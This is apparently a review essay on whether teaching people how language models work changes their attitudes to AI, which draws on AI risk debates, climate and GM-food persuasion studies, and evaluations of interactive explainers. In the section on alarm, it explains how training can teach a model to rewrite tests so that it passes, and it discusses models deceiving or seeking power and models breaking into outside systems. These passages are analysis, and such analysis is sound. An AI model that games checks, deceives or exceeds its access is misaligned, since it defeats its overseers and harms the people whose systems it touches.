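Shanahan's position is milder than many readers supposed. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regrets some of the earlier wording and rejects the idea that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor. The argument was about when words like "belief" are appropriate, which depends on what the whole system can do. A simple chatbot can't check whether a particular pot is full of water and then change its answer. A system that takes in images, fetches web pages or runs code comes a little closer to the situations in which people normally talk of belief, and one that controls a robot comes closer still. By that standard, the reassuring view is less well supported for the products of 2026 than for the bare model.

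### The case for alarm

Other writers start from how the model acquired its numbers. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) contrasts AI systems with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but no programmer wrote the rule a model uses to choose its words when it summarises a financial document, and nobody can say precisely why it chooses them. Developers select the design, the data and the training method, as a gardener selects a plant and puts up a trellis, but they can't predict the details of the result.

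Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its researchers have tried to find out what those models learned. In one medium-sized model, they identified more than 30 million internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as hedging or music that expresses discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of the total.

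The worry about danger follows from this ignorance, because developers who can't see what a model has learned struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Training might give a model an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power. Talking to the model is a poor way to find out, since a deceptive model could lie. Amodei compares it to trying to identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

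Post-training adds another reason for concern, because developers can reward a model for succeeding at a task without knowing how it succeeded. Suppose a model has to make a faulty program pass its tests. In 95% of attempts it tries to repair the program, which works one time in five. In the other 5% it rewrites the tests so that anything passes, which always works. If training only teaches the model to imitate its successful attempts, cheating makes up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) of what it imitates, or 21%. A second round raises the share to 57% and a third to 87%. Real training is more complicated and developers look out for this problem, but the example shows how rewarding success can unintentionally teach a model to cheat.

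Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They too say that engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. They argue that training systems to succeed at difficult tasks tends to make them pursue goals persistently, and that those goals need not be the ones the developers intended. They compare this with evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. In their view, a system far more capable than people, with goals that only loosely resembled what its makers wanted, would take the resources it needed, and humanity would not survive.

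The way models work supports the beginning of this argument much better than the end. Training shapes behaviour that nobody wrote, and developers can't inspect most of the result, so they can't rule out dangerous tendencies by looking. To show that such tendencies are likely and would be fatal, Yudkowsky and Soares need further claims about how goals form and how far AI will outstrip people. Amodei acknowledged this gap in 2025, when he called the arguments that training would favour deception and power-seeking vague and theoretical, and sympathised both with people who find them compelling and with people who find them laughable.

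Bender finds the talk of mysterious abilities itself suspect. Claims about such abilities usually rest on test scores, and when a model scores well on a limited set of questions, testers may simply be mistaking likely wording for reasoning. Bender and Hanna add that frightening predictions flatter the companies by making their technology look powerful. These are fair reasons to doubt grand claims about machine intelligence, including Amodei's. They count for less against worries about particular actions, such as an agent deleting a company's files, because the loss is the same whether or not the agent's makers have exaggerated its intelligence.

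### Does predicting tokens rule anything out?

People sometimes find the mechanism reassuring, reasoning that AI only predicts tokens, so it can't plan, intend or be dangerous. This argument has two premises: that AI only predicts tokens, and that a system that only predicts tokens can't plan, intend or be dangerous.

1. A language model only computes probabilities for the next token.
2. Nothing that only does this can plan, intend or be dangerous.
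3. Therefore a language model cannot plan, intend or be dangerous.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is true of the bare model, but not of a product whose software also searches the web and carries out commands. A lesson on next-token prediction teaches only the first. The second still needs to be tested, separately for planning, intention and danger.

Rhyming poetry is a good test of planning, because a program that took nothing beyond the next word into account would rhyme only by luck. Amodei reports that researchers who traced a model's internal steps saw it planning ahead for its rhymes. They also traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that the model activated the concept of Texas before answering "Austin". The model still produces one token at a time, but the computation behind each token can take account of what should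 come later. The second premise is therefore false, at least for planning on this small scale.

Intention is harder to test because people disagree about what the word requires. If it requires wanting to convey something to another person, as in Bender's account of communication, a bare model has no intentions. If it only requires representing an outcome and choosing steps that lead to it, an agent working through a long task might have them. Under either definition, knowing that a system produces its output one token at a time doesn't settle whether it has intentions.

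Software can be dangerous without planning or intending anything. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because face-matching software had wrongly linked his driving licence to footage of a theft. Bender and Hanna use the case to show how software without a mind can harm people. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of security tests that went wrong describes its models breaking into real outside systems, and those break-ins happened regardless of whether the models have minds.

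Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a more general complaint. They accept that developers build and train the models to predict tokens, but think the word "just" understates what the models are, because prediction alone can't answer simple questions about a model's output. For instance, answers about baseball and baking both come from predicting tokens, so that fact can't explain why they differ.

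### The redescription fallacy

Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the mistake behind the second premise the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). People commit it when they argue that a system can't have some mental capacity because they can describe its workings in simpler, non-mental terms, as "only statistics", "only linear algebra" or "only next-token prediction". By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, since it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think, since it is only neurons firing. The argument works only if someone also shows that a system of that kind can't have the capacity.

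Millière and Buckner argue that general facts about a model's design, size, training objective and data often can't show this, so experiments on trained models are also needed. They illustrate this with an older dispute. Critics had long argued that neural networks were fundamentally incapable of combining familiar parts into new wholes, as people do with words. Researchers tested the claim with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to turn into a sequence of actions. They left some combinations out of the training data to see whether the network could work them out. Early networks did poorly, but many later transformers, some with adjusted designs or additional data, scored well or perfectly.

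Exposing the fallacy removes one argument that chatbots can't think, but it doesn't show that they do. Good conversation isn't proof of thought either. Philosophers have long imagined a machine that stores a ready-made reply for every possible conversation, and it would converse flawlessly without understanding anything. Millière and Buckner therefore want evidence about what happens inside a model, especially from experiments that alter its internal representations and measure the effect. PatchLens users can run a small experiment of this kind by dragging the Eiffel Tower's vector into a sentence about the Colosseum.

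### What the mechanism still limits

Someone can accept all this and still hold that how a thing works limits which explanations of its behaviour are plausible. A piano can produce harmony, but someone who knows that its hammers strike strings can infer that a pianist can't make a note swell after playing it, as a violinist can. Knowing how chatbots work can likewise rule out bad explanations of their behaviour, even if it can't rule out thought.

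This reply is strongest when a chatbot talks about its own feelings. Suppose someone gives a machine a 10% chance of having feelings, and the machine then says that it is lonely. If a machine with feelings would say so 90% of the time and a machine without them 1% of the time, the chance that it has feelings rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or 91%. But developers train chatbots on human writing, and people often write about loneliness. If a chatbot without feelings would say the same thing 80% of the time, the chance rises only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or 11%. The numbers are invented, but they show how an explanation of training can make a moving statement nearly worthless as evidence without proving it false. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which Shanahan co-wrote, similarly finds little reason to take seriously what models say about their own consciousness,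 though it calls the models surely more than stochastic parrots.

The same reasoning weakens some of the evidence for alarm. Fiction is full of machines that threaten humanity, so a chatbot that makes such a threat may just be continuing a familiar story. But harmful actions do real damage even when the model is only imitating a villain.

The mechanism can also limit what a model is able to do. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but in use it has to build on its own earlier output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) stresses the difference between these two processes and attributes some planning failures to the training method. A model that always sees the correct earlier steps can learn to rely on them without learning to plan. The paper also cites work arguing that some tasks with many steps can't be learned from the answers alone but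 can be learned when the training examples spell out the steps. A real limit on planning may therefore occur under one training method and disappear under another, so a teacher who says that language models can't plan is likely to be wrong about some of them.

### A case for moderate concern

People who know the technology well can also end up between reassurance and alarm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI systems learn behaviour that nobody wrote. As Bender notes, one of their tests for whether something counts as AI is whether developers coded its behaviour directly or it emerged indirectly, such as through learning from examples. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they still compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies, and they regard a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals as speculative.

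Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that the danger depends on what people allow a system to do. Organisations will usually want it to perform reliably in minor tasks before they give it major ones, and they can limit its access, monitor it and keep the ability to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power, which can all get worse even when the technology works as intended.

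Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about institutions and the pace of change. Someone who understood transformers perfectly still wouldn't know from that whether companies will restrict their agents carefully, or whether precautions will keep up with what the agents can do. The second question is more pressing because AI has advanced very fast since 2025. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison is more about how quickly people adopt a technology than how quickly it improves.

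### What each view predicts

These writers argue about what people should conclude, but learners may not follow them. Bender tells the story of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions, so that "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise that the program understood nothing. To his shock, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately, and professional psychologists wanted to use it to make therapy more widely available. Bender argues that people imagine a mind behind fluent text by reflex. If so, a lesson on how chatbots work might change what people say about them in general without changing how they respond to one in conversation. The story suggests this but doesn't test it, because Weizenbaum didn't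 compare people who had studied the rules with people who hadn't.

The table shows what should happen if learners do reason as each group of writers does.

| View | Mind attribution | Trust | Risk perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Falls | Falls, mainly for factual claims | Fear of hostile machines falls; concern about false information and misuse stays or rises |
| Alarm | May rise for planning; no clear change for feelings | Falls, mainly trust that developers can guarantee good behaviour | Rises, most of all for loss of control |
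| Moderate concern | No clear change | Depends more on the task and the safeguards | Fear of sudden catastrophe falls; concern about discrimination, jobs and surveillance stays or rises |

A fall in trust is consistent with both reassurance and alarm, so researchers can't use it to tell which conclusion learners have drawn. Questions about loss of control distinguish the two much better than a general question about concern, because someone persuaded by Bender and Hanna might fear robots less and companies more.

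The effect may also depend on which part of the mechanism a lesson covers. People who learn only how a model repeatedly predicts and chooses the next token, as users of Transformer Explainer mostly do, get the facts that Shanahan starts from. To get the facts that worry Amodei, they would also need to learn how training shapes behaviour and how little of the trained model anyone can interpret.

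## The view that facts rarely change attitudes, tested on climate and food science

Learning how AI works may do little to change people's attitudes to it, because attitudes to a technology may depend much more on values, group loyalty, experience and trust in institutions. Both the reassuring and the alarming view assume the opposite. Researchers have tested this idea much more thoroughly on climate change and genetically modified food than on AI, and some of the lessons they gave participants explain a mechanism in much the same way as an explanation of how AI works.

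### Why facts might change little

The view that facts rarely change attitudes is a reply to the deficit model, which assumes that people hold unwarranted attitudes to a technology because they lack facts about it. If the model were right, better teaching would remove most public opposition. Critics gave the model its name. Nerlich (2017) looked for the model in the Bodmer report, a 1985 British report on the public understanding of science, and found no denigration of the public there. One of the earliest articles Nerlich found on the subject dates from 1988 and was co-written by the sociologist Brian Wynne.

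Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led the government to restrict sheep sales. Officials first said the restrictions would last about three weeks, but they lasted for years, partly because the scientists had assumed the wrong kind of soil. Farmers who doubted later announcements did so because of what they had learned about the people making them, not because they lacked facts about radioactivity. Wynne concludes that people accept scientific advice mainly when they trust the institutions and individuals who give it, and that this trust depends on the relationships and identities they feel the advice affects.

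Officials who stop blaming the public's ignorance can easily blame another shortcoming instead. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, criticises efforts that treat a lack of trust as the public's defect, much as earlier campaigns treated a lack of knowledge. Wynne (2008) asks whether such disputes are about knowledge at all, or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them. The art students' objection to training AI on artists' work without permission is one such concern.

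Surveys find a weak link between people's knowledge of science and their attitudes to it. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more general science had slightly more favourable attitudes to science, but the correlation was below 0.1 after allowing for other differences between them, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. Knowledge may not be the cause, though, because an interest in science could lead people both to learn about it and to like it.

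On some subjects, people who know more disagree more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, surveyed 1,540 American adults. Overall, people with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for skill with numbers. They should have been more worried if ignorance explained a lack of concern. Among people with egalitarian values, those with higher scores did worry more, but among people who favoured hierarchy and self-reliance, those with higher scores worried less.

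Kahan and colleagues explain the split by the social risk of disagreeing with one's group. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but an opinion that friends and neighbours reject can damage that person's standing among them. People therefore have good reason to judge evidence by what their group believes, a habit Kahan calls cultural cognition, and those who reason well are better at it. In Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia adds that some of the most scientifically literate critics listen to experts only to work out counterarguments.

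Greater scientific knowledge is linked to more polarized beliefs on some controversial subjects but not others. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used a national survey of Americans to examine six issues. On human evolution and stem cell research, people who knew more science were more likely to hold the beliefs typical of their religious or political group. This was not true of genetically modified food, which is controversial for other reasons. People who trusted science more were more likely to accept its findings on all six issues.

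Attitudes can also change without any gain in knowledge. *Six minutes to promote change* describes an experiment in which students watched one of three videos, none of which explained climate science in detail. The choice of video affected how risky they thought climate change was and how much they supported action, but not their scores on factual questions. Most attempts to persuade people about the climate have little effect, whatever the method. Across 76 experiments with 76,033 American participants, the average message shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Support for policies moved less than belief in climate change.

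### Teaching why the planet warms

The surveys are weaker evidence against the value of explaining mechanisms than they seem. Tests of science literacy include questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms and whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. Someone can answer both correctly without knowing why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If hardly anyone knows the mechanism, comparing general test scores can't show how learning it would affect attitudes.

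Ranney and Clark (2016) make this argument in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* and test the alternative. The mechanism of global warming takes only a few sentences to explain. Sunlight arrives mostly as visible light, which greenhouse gases let through. The warmed ground gives off infrared light, which those gases absorb, so the energy takes longer to escape into space. Adding more of these gases lengthens the delay and warms the planet. When Ranney and Clark surveyed 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego, none correctly described the difference between the incoming and outgoing light, and only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat. Even so, 80% accepted that the planet was warming.

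In three of the experiments that followed, people answered questions about the climate, read a 400-word explanation of the mechanism and answered the questions again. One of them recruited 38 American adults online. On a scale from 0 to 9, their average knowledge score rose from 1.9 to 4.8, and on a scale from 1 to 9, their acceptance of global warming rose from 6.3 to 6.6. Ranney and Clark express such gains as a share of the room left on the scale:

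knowledge: (4.8 − 1.9) / (9 − 1.9) = 41%

acceptance: (6.6 − 6.3) / (9 − 6.3) = 11%

Acceptance rose by similar amounts in the two experiments with university students, by 14% and 12% of the distance between their starting score and the top of the scale. Two minutes of reading therefore taught participants much of what they hadn't known and made them slightly more accepting. Of the 38 online participants, 28 answered again four to 11 days later, when their knowledge had fallen to 3.9 but their acceptance was still 6.6. Conservatives gained about as much as liberals, and of the eight most conservative participants, five became more accepting and one slightly less. Eight people are too few to rule out a political difference, but their answers show no sign of the backlash that cultural cognition might lead one to expect.

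The longest follow-up was of 63 pupils at a Californian high school, who had three 15-minute lessons in one week. Half of them also estimated six key climate statistics before hearing the true figures, while the others did the same with unrelated statistics. After 34 days, both groups still showed small gains in attitude (0.27 and 0.17 points on a nine-point scale). The pupils given the climate statistics retained about twice as much of what they had learned about the mechanism.

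Statistics also changed acceptance without any explanation. Seven surprising figures about the climate raised it by 15% of the possible increase, slightly more than the 400-word text did. Misleading figures, such as a slight cooling between 1940 and 1975, lowered it. Facts can therefore move attitudes in either direction, even when people don't learn a mechanism. Ranney and Clark still think mechanisms have a special advantage because they can break a tie between competing authorities. A person can answer one statistic with another, but anyone who accepts that greenhouse gases delay the escape of heat has to explain why adding more would make no difference.

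Most of these experiments compared people's answers before and after they read an explanation. Someone who reads an explanation from climate researchers and then answers the same questions again may guess what the researchers hope to see. Ranney and Clark checked for this in the student experiments by giving some people no questions beforehand, and found no sign of a problem. Comparing readers of the explanation with a group that reads something else is a stricter test.

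### Comparing the lesson with other material

Three teams have run such comparisons. *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts* (Taube, Ranney and colleagues) tested the 400-word text and a video version on mostly German-speaking volunteers. *Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (Rotman, Weber and Perkins, 2020) tested a different text on Americans. *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) taught American students the science of genetic modification. The table gives average scores after the lesson, except where it gives gains.

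| Experiment | People | Comparison group | Knowledge of the mechanism | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taube and colleagues, climate text | 178 | Text on communication research | 4.57 against 2.17 | Acceptance 7.00 against 6.97 |
| Taube and colleagues, climate video | 219 | Video on the consequences of warming, or no video | 6.09 against 2.93 and 2.37 | Acceptance up 0.20, against 0.21 and 0.03 |
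| Rotman and colleagues, climate text | 140 | Text on the consequences, or no text | 7.80 against 6.54 and 6.80 | Belief 5.91 against 5.79 and 6.00 |
| McPhetres and colleagues, genetic modification | 160 | Lessons on nutrition | 6.32 against 5.20 | Approval 5.06 against 4.55 |

Every lesson taught people something, but only the last clearly changed their attitudes more than the alternative did. The first result is particularly awkward for Ranney and Clark because the experiment used their own text and Ranney helped write the paper. But it isn't decisive. Based on the published averages, the true effect on acceptance could plausibly be anywhere between −0.30 and +0.36 points, a range that includes the gain of 0.3 in the earlier online experiment. The participants also started out more convinced than the Americans, which left less room for their acceptance to rise.

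In the video experiment, people who learned the mechanism became more accepting, but so did people who only heard about the consequences, so understanding why the planet warms was evidently not necessary for the change. Taube and colleagues point out that both videos made clear that humans are warming the planet, so some viewers may have gone along with what the researchers seemed to believe. Preexisting environmental attitudes predicted acceptance throughout. In a survey of 179 people, acceptance correlated at 0.49 with those attitudes and at 0.35 with knowledge of the mechanism.

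Rotman and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion than their averages suggest. Their explanation made no difference to average belief in global warming, but its readers were more likely to say that their understanding had changed, and people who said so tended to believe in it more strongly. Rotman and colleagues infer that the explanation strengthened belief by changing how well people felt they understood the subject. Comparing groups who read different things supports only the effect on reported understanding. The relationship between reported understanding and belief is a correlation, and people who already believed in global warming may have been readier to say they had learned something.

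In their second experiment, with 270 students, conservatives who knew more about science in general believed in global warming slightly less, while those who better understood the greenhouse effect believed in it more. These are correlations too, but they suggest that Kahan's findings about science literacy may not apply to knowledge of a particular mechanism. Taube and colleagues also cite an independent replication by Joslyn and Demnitz, in which an adapted version of Ranney and Clark's explanation increased the amount people would give to a climate cause, with the largest effect among conservatives.

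In a later review, *Climate change cognition and education*, Ranney and Velautham (2021) say that no single piece of information will end denial of climate change. They list ten kinds of brief material that reduce it a little, including graphs that compare the Earth's temperature with the stock market. One of the ten isn't about the climate, but it reduced Americans' nationalism and also increased their acceptance of global warming. That result fits the view that group identity matters, while the results for the other materials show that information can have an effect too.

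### Teaching how genetic modification works

McPhetres and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that teaching a mechanism can improve attitudes to a technology. They recruited 231 undergraduates, measured their knowledge and attitudes, and randomly assigned them to three weekly online lessons about either genetic modification or nutrition. They repeated the measurements in the fifth week and analysed the 160 students who had the necessary data.

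Students who learned about genetic modification approved of modified food more than before (5.06, up from 4.60) and saw it as less risky (3.07, down from 3.67). The nutrition group barely changed on either measure. By the end, the average student in the first group approved of modified food more than about two-thirds of the nutrition group did. According to the University of Rochester's summary, 68% of the first group would definitely eat modified food, compared with 48% of the nutrition group. A test of automatic associations, which measured how quickly students linked modified food with pleasant or unpleasant words, showed no change.

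The lessons avoided saying that modified food was safe and encouraged students to decide for themselves. McPhetres and colleagues contrast this with earlier campaigns that stressed low risks or listed benefits and left people more divided. However, they chose the material partly to help students answer a quiz that covered the regulations and benefits of genetic modification as well as the science. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning about its benefits. Nobody measured the students again after the fifth week, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted.

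Values still mattered more than knowledge. In a separate survey of 677 Americans, McPhetres and colleagues compared how strongly several characteristics, considered together, predicted approval of genetically modified food. A preference for natural food had a standardised weight of −0.50, compared with 0.22 for knowledge of genetic modification and 0.14 for general science knowledge. Explaining how scientists transfer genes doesn't address how much people should value naturalness.

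### When knowing the mechanism made a difference

In the more successful experiments, the mechanism bore directly on the disputed claim. If greenhouse gases delay the escape of heat, adding more of them should warm the planet unless something else cancels the effect. The link is less direct for genetic modification, but learning basic biology can remove particular fears. One of McPhetres and colleagues' quiz questions asked what eating modified food does to a person's own genes. Learning that it can't alter them removes one reason to avoid it.

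The teaching also filled a specific gap in knowledge, since almost nobody in Ranney and Clark's samples could explain the greenhouse effect, although most had heard of global warming for years. People often feel that they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In McPhetres and colleagues' experiment, the students who knew least at the start learned the most, but their attitudes didn't improve significantly more than those of better-informed students.

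These conditions don't guarantee success. The climate text that Taube and colleagues tested met both, and acceptance stayed almost the same. The strongest version of the deficit model, that people will adopt the experts' attitude once they know the facts, is therefore wrong. But the claim that facts make no difference also goes too far, and Kahan doesn't make it. In *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), he says that more information can help if no group feels that accepting it betrays its own side. Sturgis and Allum (2004) had already found that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes, but in a more complex way than the simple deficit model allows.

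### How far the comparison with AI goes

Unlike a lesson on the greenhouse effect, a lesson on next-token prediction doesn't lead to a conclusion about danger. Climate physics predicts which way the temperature will move when greenhouse gases increase, but two people can understand next-token prediction equally well and disagree about the risk without either making a mistake.

Climate teachers can also cite a scientific consensus, while experts on AI disagree widely about how dangerous it is. In experiments, participants who want to please the researchers can therefore easily tell what they are expected to believe after a climate video. A neutral explanation of transformers makes the expected answer harder to guess, so it may produce smaller changes even if people learn just as much from it. If the lesson ends with warnings about AI, participants can guess the expected answer again.

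In the Searchlight survey, 28% of Americans picked the correct account of how a chatbot responds from a list of four. Ranney and Clark set a harder task in San Diego, asking people to explain the greenhouse mechanism in their own words, and nobody gave the crucial part. Far fewer than 28% of Americans could probably describe next-token prediction without help, so there is still plenty for an explainer to teach.

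AI could resemble either case, depending on group loyalty. Where people don't treat an opinion about AI as a sign of which side they are on, genetically modified food is the better comparison, and better-informed people need not be more divided. Among artists, programmers or members of a political party that has taken a firm position, AI may be more like climate change. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* found that education made little difference to the political divide over human-caused climate change in eight countries. An average across a whole population could hide differences between groups, as it did in Kahan and colleagues' survey.

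Personal experience also matters more for AI than for climate or food science. People can't see carbon dioxide absorb infrared light, and a genetically modified tomato seems like any other when they eat it. But a chatbot user may have had hundreds of conversations before watching a five-minute explainer, and will have more afterwards. If the chatbot keeps giving useful answers, that experience may outweigh a lesson on why some of its answers are made up. People who choose to watch an explainer may differ from those who don't. When Taube and colleagues let 269 Americans decide how much of a climate explanation to watch, their interest in the information depended partly on their existing environmental attitudes.

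The climate and food experiments suggest that an explanation of how AI works will have the most effect where its facts contradict a particular belief, such as the idea that a chatbot copies each answer from a database. They give less reason to expect a change in views on machine feelings or the control of powerful agents, because knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't settle those questions.

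## Whether people learn the mechanism and can judge what they have learned

If people finish an explainer without learning how the AI system works, any change in their views must come from something else, such as the narrator's tone, the examples, or a feeling of having understood. That feeling may change their views even when it is mistaken. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people judged charts meant to explain an AI system's decisions, with and without written explanations. Adding the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points. Because people were rating themselves, we can't tell from these ratings whether they understood the charts better.

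### A web page, a blog post and a video

The most direct test of a popular explainer is Cho and colleagues' study of their own page, Transformer Explainer. They recruited adults online who wanted to know how text generators work but said they knew little about generative AI. One group used the page, another read an illustrated blog post about GPT-2, and a third watched videos from the 3Blue1Brown series. The researchers cut the post and the videos down to the six topics the page covers, which left about half an hour of material, and gave people up to 45 minutes. Everyone then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions, such as what queries, keys and values do and how temperature affects the text.

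The researchers dropped 38 people who had rushed or failed attention checks, which left 90. People who used the page got 73.3% of the answers right, or about five out of seven, and both other groups scored significantly lower. Page users did better than blog post readers on how the model turns scores into probabilities, and better than video viewers on the overall layout of the network. They did comparatively badly on the second operation in each layer, the only topic for which the page has nothing to click or adjust.

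There are reasons to be cautious about the size of this advantage. The statistical tests looked only for a difference in the page's favour, which made such a difference easier to detect. Two of the three instructors who helped choose the topics and review the quiz were also co-authors of the paper. Nobody took the quiz before the lesson or without one, so the 73.3% includes whatever people already knew or guessed. But the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the comparison is still reasonable evidence that the page taught more than the other two.

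More worryingly, the video group rated their own understanding about as highly as the page's users did, although they did no better on the quiz than the blog readers. One viewer rated their understanding four out of five, then admitted during the quiz to not remembering the details. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth story can make people feel they understand without helping them recall anything. Since videos reach millions of people, many viewers may come away more confident about how AI works than they should be.

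Lee and colleagues' study of Diffusion Explainer relied on ratings alone. Each of its 56 participants used both the interactive page and a blog post, half in each order, and 44 preferred the page. On a five-point scale, they rated the page higher than the post for explaining the guidance scale (4.29 against 2.91) and the random starting noise (4.25 against 2.88). The quiz questions, such as which guidance values the page offers, only checked that people had used the material. Given the video result, high ratings are poor evidence that participants understood diffusion. Lee and colleagues also didn't ask whether participants still thought that image generators paste stored pictures together.

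### Two interactive pages compared

Lincroft and colleagues compared Transformer Explainer with PatchLens, their own page for experimenting with a model's internal representations. They randomly assigned adults with no formal background in AI to one page or the other, then tested them with 13 multiple-choice questions.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
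| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own rating of understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

PatchLens users got 1.22 fewer answers right on average, with a 95% interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The interval includes zero, so chance could account for the difference. But the result doesn't show that the two pages teach equally well, because the interval also includes a disadvantage of 2.78 questions, more than a fifth of the test. To show that two lessons are roughly equal, researchers would need to choose a difference too small to matter, perhaps one question, and find that the whole interval lies between one fewer and one more.

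This experiment was too small to do that. The interval extends 1.56 questions either side of the estimate, which is about two standard errors (a standard error is the typical amount by which chance throws off an estimate). One standard error is therefore about 0.78 questions. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that is about 2.8 times its standard error:

2.8 × 0.78 ≈ 2.2 questions

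Reliably detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people, or roughly 240.

Some of the gap may also be unrelated to the teaching. The Transformer Explainer group started out more interested in learning about AI. One question also used the word "weights", a term for the numbers a model acquires in training, which Transformer Explainer teaches and PatchLens's guided activities don't. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 points out of 12. Transformer Explainer still came out ahead in every reanalysis, so the best guess is that it taught slightly more of what the test covered. But the test covered only what people could have learned from either page, so it left out the experiments on internal representations that make PatchLens different.

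People's ratings of their own understanding did not reflect the gap in scores. Lincroft and colleagues put the ratings on the same scale as the scores by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. The PatchLens group's average rating of 3.45 becomes 61%, slightly above its score of 57%, while the other group's 3.30 becomes 58%, well below its score of 67%. This doesn't prove that one group was overconfident, since nobody told participants that a rating of 3 should mean getting half the answers right. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. However, 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics, so a learner's rating may be a poor guide to which parts they have understood.

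PatchLens users scored lowest on three topics: how examples in a prompt affect the answer, how a model's confidence differs from its correctness, and how producing an answer differs from retrieving one. Their self-ratings also exceeded their scores most on these topics. Someone who doesn't understand the difference between producing and retrieving may still believe that a chatbot looks up its replies in a database, even after a lesson on how it produces them. Only one question tested that topic, so a larger study would have to confirm the weakness.

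Before designing the page, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students used a coding notebook to see which tokens a model's vectors came closest to at each layer. Most said they understood text generation better afterwards, but the students who had been most confident at the start that they could explain it became less confident. One of them, who had a background in computer science, reported understanding "a lot less" than before.

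The researchers see the drop as a healthy correction, because the same students were making competent observations about the model. They may be right, but people who start near the top of a scale have the most room to fall, and unusually high ratings tend to be less extreme the second time even if nothing happens in between. With 13 people and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the drop came from the lesson.

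### Did tutorials lower scores on language models?

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 605 American adults. Two descriptions of its results seem to conflict. Its abstract says that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy across topics", but Lincroft and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that scores on the topic of language models fell in every group, including one that had no tutorial.

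Both descriptions have some basis. Each participant was assigned one of four topics, which were the assumptions built into datasets, diversity, fairness and language models. For each topic, one group used an interactive page, another read a PDF version and a third got no tutorial. The interactive page on language models let people hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there. Test scores rose among people who used the interactive pages on the other three topics. Scores on language models fell in all three groups, but the fall was statistically significant only in the two groups that had a tutorial. The abstract's phrase "across topics" is therefore accurate for three of the four topics if it refers to test scores, and for all four if it refers to how people rated themselves.

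The rises and the fall in scores are both weak evidence about the tutorials, because Zhao and colleagues asked different questions before and after. On fairness, users of the interactive page went from 47% to 77%, but people who had no tutorial gained even more, going from 39% to 75%, so the second set of questions was probably easier. The second set on language models may have been harder, in which case scores could fall without anyone becoming more confused. In the interactive group, the first set on language models was about a model that summarises scientific papers, and the second was about a lawyer who drafts a court document with ChatGPT.

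Comparing the groups with each other avoids much of this problem. On the topic of language models, final scores were 66% for people who used the interactive page, 68% for those who read the PDF and 63% for those who had no tutorial. Across all four topics, after adjusting for first scores, neither the PDF readers nor the people without a tutorial did significantly worse than users of the interactive pages.

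The questions tested whether people could spot risks and choose sensible precautions, such as having a lawyer check the cases that a chatbot cites, rather than whether they understood the mechanism. People could answer them all correctly without knowing that the model predicts tokens, and could get them wrong even if they understood this. The experiment therefore can't show that the mechanism is too hard for most people to learn.

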